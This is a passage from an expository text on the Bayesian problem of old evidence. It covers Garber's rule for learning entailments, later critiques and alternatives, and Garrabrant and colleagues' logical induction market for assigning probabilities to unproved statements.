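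The possible states of the world are then all the ways of marking the atomic sentences true or false. With the three atomic sentences h, e and "h ⊢ e", there are eight states, and "h ⊢ e" is false in four of them. If the diagnosing system sets up its problem this way, it keeps the whole $70 in some states, so the sale no longer guarantees a loss. It can have credence 0.7 in the entailment and still be coherent relative to these states.

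Garber acknowledges that his approach is close in spirit to Hacking's appeal to what is possible for a particular agent. But he did not want to define coherence by what the agent knows, because that would bring the difficult concept of knowledge into the theory and leave it with little mathematical structure. He instead requires agents to be certain of every *tautology* of the local language, meaning every compound sentence that is true whether its atomic parts are true or false. This requirement is much weaker than logical omniscience but still demanding, since anyone can check the eight combinations of truth values for three atomic sentences, but thirty atomic sentences have more than a billion.

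### What makes the new sentence an entailment

So far, "h ⊢ e" could just as well stand for "today is Tuesday". To tie it to its intended meaning, Garber adds a condition that he labels (K\*):

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

Under (K\*), the agent gives credence 0 to the case in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false, which removes one of the eight states. An agent certain of both A and "A ⊢ B" must then also be certain of B. Eva and Hartmann (2019) report in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that philosophers generally find the condition uncontroversial.

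Garber proves three theorems about the rule. They cover a language far larger than any one problem needs, with infinitely many atomic sentences, all their compounds, and a sentence for the entailment between any two of these. He leaves out only entailments between sentences that are themselves about entailment.

Theorem T1 lists what follows from (K\*). If an agent is certain that A entails B, its credence in B given A must be 1. If it then learns that B is false, it must become certain that A is false. If it learns that A entails two statements that contradict each other, it must give A credence 0. If it learns that B follows both from A and from not-A, it must be certain of B.

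We would expect these things of an entailment, but (K\*) does not capture everything about entailment. Garber notes that the condition would also hold if "A ⊢ B" simply meant "A and B". It also does not require an agent to combine two entailments into a third, so an agent could have credence 0.9 that A entails B and B entails C, but only 0.5 that A entails C. Garber could have ruled this out with a further condition, but each added condition would have brought his agents closer to logical omniscience.

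Theorem T2 shows that (K\*) alone does not bring back logical omniscience. Some coherent credences obey (K\*) and give every entailment sentence a value strictly between 0 and 1, except sentences stating that a tautology entails a contradiction, which get 0.

This permits some odd combinations of credences. Suppose A is "it is raining and cold" and B is "it is raining". The agent must be certain that A is not true while B is false, since that is a tautology, but it may still doubt the sentence "A ⊢ B". Garber replies that being certain that a statement is true differs from being certain that it is true because of its logical form. Anyone who is still uncomfortable can require certainty about entailments as simple as this one. The agent could still be uncertain whether a physical theory entails a measurement, because deriving one from the other takes a richer kind of logic. But Garber warns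 against requiring certainty in "A ⊢ B" whenever the agent is certain that A is not true while B is false. Under that requirement, an agent certain of the evidence would have to be certain that every hypothesis entails it.

T2 does not cover old evidence, because the credences that Garber constructs in its proof give the value 1 only to tautologies, and the motion of Mercury is not a tautology. Theorem T3 extends the result to old evidence. For any credences between 0 and 1 in h and in h ⊢ e, there are infinitely many sets of coherent credences that include those two values, obey (K\*), give e credence 1, and raise the credence in h when the agent conditionalizes on h ⊢ e. The theorem excludes only some special cases, such as those in which the logical form of e already settles whether h is true.

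### From 0.4 to 0.75

Garber illustrates T3 with an agent whose credence is 0.4 in h, 1 in e and 0.4 in h ⊢ e. It also has credence 0.3 that h is true *and* entails e. When it discovers the entailment, its credence in h becomes

P(h and h ⊢ e) / P(h ⊢ e) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The evidence was certain throughout, yet the credence in h has nearly doubled.

The result depends entirely on the joint credence of 0.3, which the three other credences do not determine. If the agent treated h and the claim that h entails e as independent, the joint credence would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Garber's proof starts from this neutral value and adds a small amount, in this case 0.14. With a joint credence of exactly 0.16, learning the entailment would leave the credence in h unchanged, and with a lower one it would reduce it. The table compares Garber's agent with two others, all three of them certain of e.

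| Case | h rises | h stays | h falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true and entails e | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| h is true and does not entail e | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| h is false and entails e | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| h is false and does not entail e | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Credence in h before the discovery | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Credence in h after the discovery | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The three agents start with the same credences in h, in e and in the entailment. They are all coherent, obey (K\*) and conditionalize on the same discovery. With other joint credences, an agent's credence in h could end up anywhere from 0 to 1. Garber therefore showed that a coherent agent can become more confident in a theory by discovering that it entails old evidence, but not that a rational agent must.

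### When the discovery should raise a credence

According to Garber, discovering that h entails e raises an agent's credence in h if and only if the agent had thought the entailment more likely if h is true than if h is false. In his example, these two credences are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17.

This condition is plausible for the diagnosing system. After the rerun, the odds of C, the faulty code, to M, the faulty machine, stood at 27 to 2. Suppose that, before reading the date function line by line, the system gives "C ⊢ F" credence 0.8 if C is true, because in that case the suspected fault probably explains the eleven failures it can already see. If M is true, the failures came from somewhere else, and it would be a coincidence if the suspected fault happened to break the same eleven checks. The system therefore gives "C ⊢ F" only 0.05 in that case. When it derives the entailment,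 the odds become

27 × 0.8 to 2 × 0.05, which is 216 to 1,

and the credence in C rises from 0.93 to about 0.995. The credence in F stays at 1 the whole time.

Jeffrey reads Newton's work on the tides in the same way. Newton thought that universal gravitation ought to explain the tides if it was true and quite probably would not if it was false, so he counted the explanation in its favour. Jeffrey also describes a case in which discovering an entailment should lower one's credence in a theory. Suppose someone finds that a theory of acupuncture entails the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the increase in light's wavelength as the light moves away from a massive body. A theory of acupuncture should not entail anything about light, so the most likely explanation is that the theory contradicts itself and therefore entails everything.

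A scientist who builds a hypothesis specifically to yield a known result is certain of the entailment from the start, so conditionalizing on it changes nothing. Garber accepts that the entailment should make no difference here, because the scientist already took the evidence into account when choosing a starting credence for the hypothesis.

The sentence an agent conditionalizes on need not be about entailment. Glymour proposed a different relation, called *bootstrapping*. Roughly, evidence e supports a hypothesis h relative to a theory T if one can use T to calculate an instance of h from e, and the calculation could have given a result that contradicts h. Garber objected that such support is too easy to find. Given an equation from physics and some figures from a sociological survey, one can nearly always invent a theory that links them. He proposed treating "e supports h by bootstrapping,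 relative to T" as an atomic sentence. An agent that finds T contrived can then have starting credences on which learning this sentence barely changes its credence in h.

Historians must determine whether real scientists have reasoned as Garber describes. In Einstein's case, they would have to show that he was at first unsure whether his theory entailed the advance of the perihelion, that he thought this entailment more likely if the theory was true, and that deriving the advance raised his confidence in the theory. Garber expected the historical details to support his account, but called this only an intuition. When Garber presented the paper in Minnesota, Glymour suggested that Einstein's case fits the account.

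A theorem guaranteeing that credence in the theory rises under reasonable assumptions would not depend on historical research. Garber looked for an illuminating general description of when a theory should seem more likely to entail the evidence if it is true than if it is false, but could not find one. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, calls him only partly successful in this part of the work. Eva and Hartmann add that suitable credences must be plausible for real scientists as well as mathematically possible.

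## Objections to Garber and later solutions to the old-evidence problem

Garber's rule depends on the sentence "H ⊢ E" meaning that H entails E, but his condition (K\*) requires only that an agent certain of both H and H ⊢ E also be certain of E.

### Does the new sentence mean "entails"?

As van Fraassen (1988) argued in *The problem of old evidence*, this is not enough. He imagines a stubborn Bayesian who insists that a scientist who grows more confident must have conditionalized on something, and who labels that unknown "H ⊢ E". Labelling it this way doesn't solve the problem, and Garber's account does better only if the new sentence behaves like a statement of entailment.

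The natural addition is *conditional proof*, the rule that if one can derive B by assuming A, one may conclude that A entails B. Van Fraassen's version for credences requires an agent to be certain that A entails B if it gives "A and not B" credence 0 and would still do so whatever it learned later. Conditionalization never raises a credence from 0, so the second condition holds whenever the first does. Once the diagnosing system is certain that the eleven checks failed (F), it gives credence 0 to "the code is faulty (C) and F is false". It must then be certain that C ⊢ F before it has read any of the date function.

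Garber had warned against this requirement. Van Fraassen proves that an agent that obeys both (K\*) and conditional proof always has the same credence in "A ⊢ B" as in "not both A and not-B", so the requirement follows and the problem of old evidence returns in full.

One solution applies the test to the credences the agent would have if it did not know F. Van Fraassen thinks this is hopeless for real science. To know how physicists would have judged general relativity without the facts about Mercury, we would have to imagine a century of astronomy that missed those facts, and physicists with that history might not have been ready for Einstein's theory.

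A better reply is that the users of Garber's hand-held calculator supply the meaning of "C ⊢ F" themselves, so the formalism does not have to define entailment, just as it does not have to define "faulty code". This answers the objection, but the agent must then rely mostly on its own judgement.

Eells objects in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that Garber requires agents to know too much logic in some cases and too little in others. The agent must be certain of every tautology in its local language, however long, yet it may doubt "everything red is red" if the language treats that sentence as atomic. It may even have to recognize that one compound sentence follows from another while being allowed to miss a connection of the same form between H and E. Eells would require agents to see easy inferences but allow them to miss hard ones. He did not work out this proposal, but Skipper and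 Bjerring's limit of n inference steps is one way to do so.

### Which problem does the rule solve?

Eells also distinguished several problems of old evidence. They differ in whether the theory or the evidence came first, and in when someone asks whether the evidence supports the theory.

| Order of events | When someone asks | Eells's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, then evidence | Years later | The evidence raised the credence when it arrived, and so it still counts |
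| Evidence, then a theory that nobody built to explain it | When the theory appears | This case needs a rule like Garber's |
| Evidence, then a theory that nobody built to explain it | Years later | Whatever raised the credence at the time still counts |
| Evidence, then a theory that someone built to explain it | At any time | The evidence does not support the theory |

To handle questions about evidence that people ask years later, Eells distinguishes confirming a theory from being evidence for it. Confirmation is a one-time event in which an agent learns something and its credence in the theory rises. E is evidence for H if such an event took place in the past.

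This makes whether E supports a theory depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. Suppose an agent starts with credence 0.5 in a theory. Learning E alone would raise this to 0.7, learning D alone would raise it to 0.9, and learning both would bring it to 0.8. E then counts for the theory if it comes first, because it raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.7, but against the theory if it comes after D, because it lowers the credence from 0.9 to 0.8. Brian Skyrms suggested comparing the credence given all the evidence with the credence given all of it except E. Here those credences are 0.8 and 0.9, so E counts against the theory in either order.

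A more serious difficulty concerns what Einstein's evidence was. On Garber's account, Einstein's credence in general relativity rose when he discovered an entailment. By Eells's definition, the entailment then became evidence for the theory, but Mercury's orbit did not. Sprenger (2015) points out this gap in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, and Howson makes it his main complaint.

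### Theories built to fit the evidence

Under Garber's rule, scientists gain no support for a theory by building it around known facts, because they already know that the theory entails them. Sprenger adds that the less an agent expected an entailment, the more it can support the theory. Learning the entailment cannot raise the agent's credence in H above P(H)/P(H ⊢ E). An agent with credence 0.3 in H can therefore reach at most 0.33 if its credence in the entailment was 0.9, but could in principle become certain of H if that credence was 0.3.

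Eells allows that a theory built to explain E may still be supported by its simplicity, by independent evidence, or by the fact that it would explain E if true. But his view that E itself gives the theory no support looks too strict. The food inspector thought of contaminated test strips *because* all five dishes tested positive, yet she reasonably took those results to support the idea. Garber's rule cannot help her, since she needs a way to score a newly invented hypothesis on old data.

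### What makes the credence rise?

Garber had shown only that learning an entailment can raise the credence in H. Jeffrey proved that it must do so under certain assumptions. Besides (K\*) and the certainty of E, he assumed that the agent is unsure whether H entails E and whether H entails not-E, and is sure that it does not entail both. His last assumption does most of the work:

P(H given that H entails E or entails not-E) ≥ P(H).

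In words, learning that H makes some definite prediction about E would not lower the agent's credence in H. Since E is true, H is false if it entails not-E. So if H makes a definite prediction about E, it can be true only if it entails E, and learning that it does must raise the agent's credence in H.

Jeffrey's assumption is hard to defend. Suppose the agent thinks H equally likely to entail E and to entail not-E. Since E is known to be true, H is refuted in half of the cases in which it makes a prediction about E, so the assumption can hold only if the agent's initial credence in H was at most 0.5. Eells objects that a theory with a credence of 0.6 would fall outside the rule for no good reason. Sprenger thinks Jeffrey confused a reason to work on a theory with a reason to believe it. A theory that makes precise predictions deserves attention, but it runs a greater risk of being wrong.

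Nor is the assumption necessary. Eells imagines an investigator who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise consequences for Mercury but doubts that they match the observations. Her credences might be these:

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| H entails E | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| H entails not-E | 0 | 0.10 |
| H entails neither | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Her credence in H is 0.60. Learning only that H makes a prediction would lower it to 0.09/0.20 = 0.45, which violates Jeffrey's assumption. Learning that H entails E would raise it to 0.09/0.10 = 0.90.

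John Earman tried other assumptions. One is that H is more probable if it entails E than if it makes no prediction about E, which Sprenger considers too close to the conclusion. Another is that the agent is certain from the start that H entails either E or not-E. Einstein did not have that certainty, and even his published paper on Mercury lacked a proof that his solution of the equations was the only one.

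Eells concludes that no general justification exists and that none is needed. Bayesians look at the agent's background beliefs to decide whether evidence supports a theory, rather than trying to prove from general principles that it supports every theory it seems to support. They can do the same with entailments. This is a fair defence of Garber, but accepting it means giving up on a rule that would correct an agent with badly chosen credences.

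### Explanations and rival explanations

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, looked for assumptions that say only which credences are larger than which. They also dropped entailment. In its place they put two sentences:

- X: H adequately explains E.
- Y: H's best competitor adequately explains E.

With E certain, they assume four things:

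1. P(H given X and not-Y) > P(H given neither)
2. P(H given X and not-Y) > P(H given Y and not-X)
3. P(H given both) > P(H given Y and not-X)
4. P(H given both) ≥ P(H given neither)

Their theorem is that P(H given X) > P(H). The following credences satisfy the conditions and show why it holds.

| Credence in H | The rival does not explain E | The rival explains E |
|---|---|---|
| H explains E | 0.80 | 0.50 |
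| H does not explain E | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Every number in the upper row is at least as large as every number in the lower row. The agent's credence in H given X is an average of the upper row, and its credence in H given not-X is an average of the lower row. If the agent thinks the rival has a 0.2 chance of explaining E whether or not X is true, these averages are 0.74 and 0.34. If its credence in X is 0.5, learning X raises its credence in H from 0.54 to 0.74.

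The conditions look reasonable for Einstein in 1915, since a physicist would surely have thought better of general relativity if it alone explained Mercury's orbit than if only Newton's theory did, or if neither did. But Eva and Hartmann note that the rival explanations, such as an unseen planet called Vulcan or a ring of matter around the Sun, were no longer serious competitors. If a physicist was already certain that no rival explained the orbit, only the left column matters, and the theorem reduces to the first condition. That condition is then the claim that learning X raises the credence in H, so in the most famous case of old evidence the theorem comes close to assuming what it proves.

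Eva and Hartmann also object that the four conditions allow credence in H to fall when the agent learns that H explains E and its rival does not. Suppose an agent's credence in H is 0.9 if both hypotheses explain E, 0.5 if only H does, 0.4 if neither does, and 0.1 if only the rival does. These values satisfy all four conditions. If the agent also thinks it very likely that both explain E, its overall credence in H can be about 0.8, and it would drop to 0.5 when the agent learned that only H explains E.

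They repair this by turning the "≥" in the fourth condition into "=", so that a draw between H and its rival counts the same whether both succeed or both fail. Then they propose something simpler. Let A be the sentence "H is the only available hypothesis that adequately explains E". They assume only that H is more probable if A is true than if it is false. As the agent grows more confident in A, it revises its credence in H:

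new P(H) = P(H given A) × new P(A) + P(H given not-A) × new P(not-A).

Suppose the agent's credence in H is 0.8 given A and 0.3 given not-A. If a derivation raises its credence in A from 0.2 to 0.9, its credence in H rises from 0.40 to 0.75. The agent need not become certain of A, which suits a case like Einstein's, where the work was incomplete and somebody might still have found another explanation. The assumption about A is again equivalent to assuming that learning A would raise the credence in H, which is at least very plausible. But the formula does not determine how far a derivation should raise the credence in A.

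### Credences from before the evidence

Sprenger combines the discovery of an entailment with *counterfactual credences*, the credences someone would have in different circumstances. Howson had earlier proposed to judge old evidence by the credences the agent would have if it did not know E. Eells objected that there may be no such credences. An agent's knowledge of E may once have saved its life, so that without that knowledge it would now have no credences.

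Sprenger avoids the agent's biography by describing a hypothetical scientist. This scientist understands the theories and what they imply for observations in general, but reasons imperfectly and does not know the full record of past observations. Write p for the scientist's credences and R for "H ⊢ E". Sprenger assumes:

1. p(E given H and R) = 1.
2. p(E given not-H and R) = p(E given not-H and not-R), and this is above 0.
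3. p(E given H and not-R) is less than the odds of R given H divided by the odds of R given not-H.

The second condition is that we learn nothing from the predictions of a false theory. Suppose Steven has cancelled a ski trip and then mentions that he would have bought a winter jacket if he had gone. This should not change our minds about whether he will buy one. The third condition is simpler when the scientist thinks H is equally likely to entail E whether H is true or false. The two odds are then equal, so their ratio is 1, and the condition requires only that E is not certain when H is true but does not entail E.

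Sprenger proves from these assumptions that p(H given E and R) > p(H given E). Suppose the scientist has credence 0.3 in H and 0.5 in R, and treats them as independent. E has probability 0.2 if H is true but doesn't entail E, and 0.1 if H is false.

p(H given E) = 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.25 = 0.18/0.25 = 0.72

p(H given E and R) = 0.15/(0.15 + 0.035) ≈ 0.81

Under Garber's rule, discovering the entailment changed nothing if H and the entailment were independent. Here the discovery raises the credence in H, because the scientist treats H and R as independent *before* taking account of E. Once E is known, R has a probability of 0.83 if H is true and 0.5 if it is false. Sprenger in effect starts with assumptions about someone who has not yet seen the evidence and derives the inequality that Garber needed. A second theorem replaces the 1 in the first condition with a slightly lower number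 and tightens the third condition to match. It covers explanations that fall short of entailment and proofs so complex that nobody fully trusts them.

Eva and Hartmann doubt that the description picks out a single set of credences, since cosmologists who understand the same theories and data disagree about how probable the data make dark matter. Eva and Hartmann also object to the third condition, because one can be nearly sure of E for reasons that have nothing to do with H. Someone sitting at a desk may be almost certain that it is sunny outside, although sitting at a desk does not explain the sunshine. This is a counterexample only if R is less likely when H is true. With probabilities of 0.48 and 0.50, for example, the limit in the third condition is about 0.92, and a credence of 0.95 in E would exceed it.

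### Explanations that are not deductions

Hartmann and Fitelson, like Sprenger, wanted to extend Garber's approach to theories that explain the evidence without entailing it. Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that this extension fails.

His main example is a patient with lung cancer whose doctors wonder whether the patient smokes. Suppose that 20% of people smoke, and that 15% of smokers and 1% of others get lung cancer. The doctors should have credence 0.03/(0.03 + 0.008), or about 0.79, that the patient smokes. If they then learn that smoking *explains* lung cancer, they should stay at 0.79, because that credence already reflects the frequencies. Learning X therefore does not raise the credence in H, and the conclusion of Hartmann and Fitelson's theorem is false here. If the doctors learn the frequencies only now,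 they have new evidence, and there is no old-evidence problem.

Kinney then considers a case without frequencies. Two materials are stored together for the only time in history, and the warehouse catches fire. Later a chemist proposes a theory on which the two together will probably ignite. The fire seems to support the theory, even though it is old evidence. But Hartmann and Fitelson's first condition requires that the theory be more likely to explain the fire if the theory is true than if it is false, and Kinney sees nothing to justify this when there are no similar events. He also does not think that truth and explanatory power are correlated in general. For example, Hotelling's model in economics falsely assumes that people move along a line, yet it explains why electronics shops cluster on the same street.

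The warehouse argument is less convincing against Sprenger. On the account of explanation that Kinney uses for Hartmann and Fitelson, "H explains E" means that H makes E sufficiently probable. Someone who does not yet know about the fire should then expect it more if the theory is true and explains it than if the theory is true and does not. When truth and explanatory power are independent, Sprenger's third condition requires nothing more. The smoking case does show that "explains" adds nothing once the probabilities are known. But an agent can still usefully discover, by calculation, that a theory gives E a high probability. This calculation is a deduction, and Kinney already accepts Garber's rule for entailments.

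### Mercury's orbit as the evidence

Howson rejects Garber's whole approach. He finds it bizarre that a physical theory should gain support from a statement of logic, which one can translate into a statement about whole numbers. His stronger objection is that Garber has to contradict the physicists. Einstein wrote that Mercury's motion was an important confirmation of his theory, and nearly all physicists have agreed, but Garber has to say that the discovery of an entailment confirmed it instead. Howson replies that the discovery may have *caused* Einstein's confidence to rise without supporting the theory, just as a drug could have.

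Howson's alternative uses only Bayes's theorem, written with odds:

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

Astronomers had measured the unexplained part of Mercury's advance at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, and Einstein's theory gave 43. The probability of the observation is therefore close to 1 given general relativity and tiny given Newton's theory. Suppose the ratio of these two probabilities is 100,000. A prior probability of 0.01 for general relativity then rises to about 0.999, so it hardly matters whether the prior was 0.01 or 0.05. A negligible prior would make a difference, since one in a million would rise only to about 0.09.

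These calculations require P(E) to be below 1, even though everyone already knew E. Howson keeps it below 1 by treating probabilities as relations between statements, as an *objective Bayesian* does. The probability of the observation given Newton's theory then depends on the theory's content and not on whether anyone knows of the observation. He now regards counterfactual credences, which he once defended, as an inconsistent attempt to get the same result from personal degrees of belief.

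This method also relies on the prior to keep theories built to fit the evidence from receiving high credence. In an example adapted from Howson, a fair coin is tossed 100 times, and the hypothesis is that the coin was bound to give exactly the observed sequence and that most of the moon is green cheese. This hypothesis gives the result probability 1, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair gives it 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Only a prior at or near 0 keeps the first hypothesis from ending up more probable than the second. Howson lets expert opinion and virtues such as simplicity guide the prior, and accepts that they will often leave it vague.

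Howson's account explains well why Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, then and now, but it does not describe Einstein's state of knowledge before the derivation. An ideal reasoner with both the theory and the data would have known the right ratio all along, and Howson says that Einstein almost certainly did not reason this way. He thinks this is no worse a problem for his account than truths nobody can prove in practice are for logic. Yet an agent in the middle of a derivation still needs some credence in the theory. Howson grants that Bayesians urgently need an account of credences in mathematical statements, including statements about entailment.

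### Separate credences for separate tasks

In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher (2021) keeps personal credences but, like Elga and Rayo, lets one agent have several sets of them. He applies this idea, *fragmentation*, to the deliberate assessment of a theory. Each fragment consists of a task, a set of credences and the background knowledge that the agent uses for that task.

When Einstein lectures on astronomy, his credence in Mercury's anomaly is 1. When he assesses general relativity, he uses a fragment whose background knowledge excludes the anomaly. In that fragment his credence in the anomaly is below 1, so ordinary conditionalization on it can raise his credence in the theory. A physicist today can do the same, so the proposal also covers questions people ask years later. It also treats Mercury's orbit itself as the evidence, as Howson wanted.

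Without limits, an agent could use whichever fragment gives the answer it likes. Fleisher therefore requires that the credences an agent would have before any evidence be the same in every fragment, or at least close according to a distance measure. This stops an agent from trusting past experience in one fragment and betting against it in another.

Leaving the evidence out is difficult because an agent's other beliefs may imply it. Suppose the diagnosing system sets F aside to assess the faulty-code hypothesis in light of the eleven failures. It can still infer F from its record that the *same* eleven checks failed again on the second machine. It has to weaken that record, perhaps to "whatever failed in the morning failed again", or give up its belief about the rerun altogether. Logic alone does not determine which it should do. Fleisher suggests that an agent should give up the beliefs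 with the least explanatory value, and allows that agents may reasonably make different choices.

Fleisher argues that the older solutions already rely on fragments, since Garber uses a special language for each problem and the counterfactual approach uses a second set of credences. He is largely right, but Garber's language also has a sentence for the entailment. Fleisher deliberately leaves the problem of logical omniscience unsolved. If the agent knows within its fragment what general relativity entails, Mercury's orbit supports the theory as soon as the agent considers it, so the agent's credences don't change when it finishes the derivation.

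### What an agent has to supply

Each of these rules works out a new credence from others, and the agent has to bring those with it.

| Proposal | What the agent must supply |
|---|---|
| Garber | Its credence in H, and how likely H is to entail E if H is true and if it is false |
| Hartmann and Fitelson | Its credence in H in each of the four cases, and the probability of each case (the theorem alone gives only a direction) |
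| Eva and Hartmann | Its credence in H if H is the only explanation and if it is not, and its new credence that H is the only one |
| Sprenger | A hypothetical scientist's credences in H, in the entailment and in E |
| Howson | Prior odds for H, and the probability of E given H and given its rivals |
| Fleisher | Credences from before any evidence, and a choice of what to set aside along with E |

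Under Garber's rule, the diagnosing system raised its credence in C from 0.93 to about 0.995 because it had assigned the entailment a probability of 0.8 if the code was at fault and 0.05 if the machine was. If the second probability had been 0.5, its credence would have risen only to 0.96, and if both had been 0.8, its credence would have stayed at 0.93. The system has to choose these probabilities before it knows whether C entails F, and choosing them must take less work than finding out.

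## Algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved statements

The diagnosing system's credences of 0.8 and 0.05 in "C entails F" were guesses about a derivation it had not yet carried out. To make such guesses, a computer needs a procedure for producing them and revising them as it calculates further.

### Credences over a limited stock of sentences

In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that an agent with limited deductive ability should have *local probabilities*, which are credences over a finite collection of sentences it can handle. These credences have to respect only the logical connections that the agent can establish within the collection. When the agent adds a sentence, it can establish more connections and may have to revise its existing credences.

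Suppose that before multiplying 17 by 23, the engineer has narrowed the product down to three candidates, with credence 0.4 in 391, 0.3 in 381 and 0.3 in 401. She then considers, for the first time, the sentence that the product is a multiple of 17. 401 is not a multiple of 17, because it is only 7 less than 17 × 24, which is 408. So without multiplying 17 by 23, she can drop 401 and rescale her other two credences, to 0.57 in 391 and 0.43 in 381.

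Local probabilities suit an agent that works through a problem piece by piece, but the engineer has to choose the starting values by judgement. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make a similar complaint about Hacking's rule, which applies once an agent has proved that one sentence implies another but gives no guidance while the agent only suspects it. They propose judging credences by their performance over time across a great many sentences.

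### A market for unproved sentences

A *logical inductor* is a sequence of credences, with a new set for each day, that passes a test based on an imaginary stock market.

The market gets its established facts from a *deductive process*, which adds a finite number of proved sentences to a list each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a public database to which mathematicians submit computer-checked proofs.

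Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent posts a price for every share each day and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.

Traders place orders based on the prices so far. The test considers only traders that run in *polynomial time*, meaning that their running time on day n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. They can run for longer every day, but many proofs will still be too long for them to find.

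Most sentences remain undecided on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues consider that value under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems released so far and the meanings of "not", "and" and "or". A trader *exploits* the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these assignments, while its gains have no upper limit.

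Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50. It then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 on every remaining valuation.

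A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues present this as a weaker form of the Dutch book test. Unlike Hacking's bookmaker, a trader may act on things the agent has missed, but it has limited computing power and must make unlimited profits from a limited stake to exploit the market.

This partly answers Eells's complaint that Hacking's test excuses anyone who fails to notice their own incoherence. If an efficient program could detect a recurring fault in the agent's credences, some trader would use that program to make unlimited profits. The agent therefore has to correct such faults eventually, whether or not it has noticed them. An isolated mistake does not count against the agent, because no trader can make unlimited profits from one mistake.

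### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can generate such a market for any deductive process. Generating one is difficult because prices and traders' actions depend on each other.

Suppose one trader responds to a price p by buying 0.7 − p shares of a sentence, where a negative number means selling. Another buys 2 × (0.4 − p) shares. Together they buy 1.5 − 3p shares, which is zero when p is 0.5, so the algorithm posts a price of 50 cents.

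With many sentences, the demand for one may depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result about continuous functions. Each price can be adjusted by adding the number of shares that traders want at the current prices and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, traders buy only what already costs $1 and sell only what already costs nothing, so they cannot gain. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices to keep the possible gain on day n below 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps the total below $1 forever.

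The theorem requires traders' orders to change smoothly with the price. Otherwise, a trader could buy shares in the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" at any price under 50 cents and sell them at 50 cents or more, so it would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change smoothly from buying to selling must place no order at some price in between.

There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm combines them into a single large trader, adding more each day, and sets prices that this combination cannot exploit. It also gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the trader has left. A trader with a record of losses therefore has less influence on prices than one with a record of gains.

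### What an inductor eventually gets right

The price of each sentence converges to a fixed value. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. The final values also obey the probability axioms and give every theorem a credence of 1. Reaching 1 for every theorem is easy on its own, since a program could do it by giving every sentence a credence of 0 until it found a proof.

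A logical inductor can become confident in theorems long before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and the program takes far longer to run on each larger input. One can prove the claim for any particular input n by running the program, but that might take centuries. The logical inductor's credence on day n that the claim holds for input n nevertheless approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true of any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can list, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

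An inductor also learns how sentences are related. If a computation must output 0, 1 or 2, the inductor's credences in the three outcomes come to add up to about 1, even if it cannot tell which is right. If the truth of a sequence of sentences looks random to every efficient method, the inductor's credences come to match how often those sentences are true. It gives a credence of about 0.1 to the claim that a given very distant digit of π is a 7, which is the answer Savage's bettor needed.

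Calibration is guaranteed only in the limit, and only if there is one. If the inductor prices a sequence of sentences near 0.8 and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to 0.8. But the proportion may never converge. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is entirely true or entirely false depending on its own distant digit of π. A sensible reasoner who cannot compute the digits has to give each sentence a credence of 0.5. Yet at the end of any long block of true sentences, at least 90% of all the sentences so far will have been true, so the reasoner will look badly calibrated.

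A logical inductor does not need Garber's separate sentence for each entailment, because it computes new credences each day instead of conditionalizing the old ones. Its revisions still resemble conditionalization in that, in the long run, its current credence in a sentence matches the credence it expects to have later. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should handle old evidence properly, but call the case of their own algorithm "interesting but unclear".

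### Limits of the guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute-force search, and they have only poor bounds on how long it takes to reach good ones.

The guarantees also permit very bad credences on particular days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and all the theorems would still apply. Most of the timing results concern infinite sequences of similar sentences rather than single sentences such as a famous conjecture. The criterion allows any price for a conjecture on the day before someone settles it.

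Two logical inductors can disagree about an unproved sentence for a long time, and the criterion doesn't determine which one to believe. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) gives another account of fair bets on unproved statements, which also considers traders with limited computing power. MacFie discusses the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which establish a result with high probability when a full proof would cost too much. He argues that any such probability would be partly subjective.

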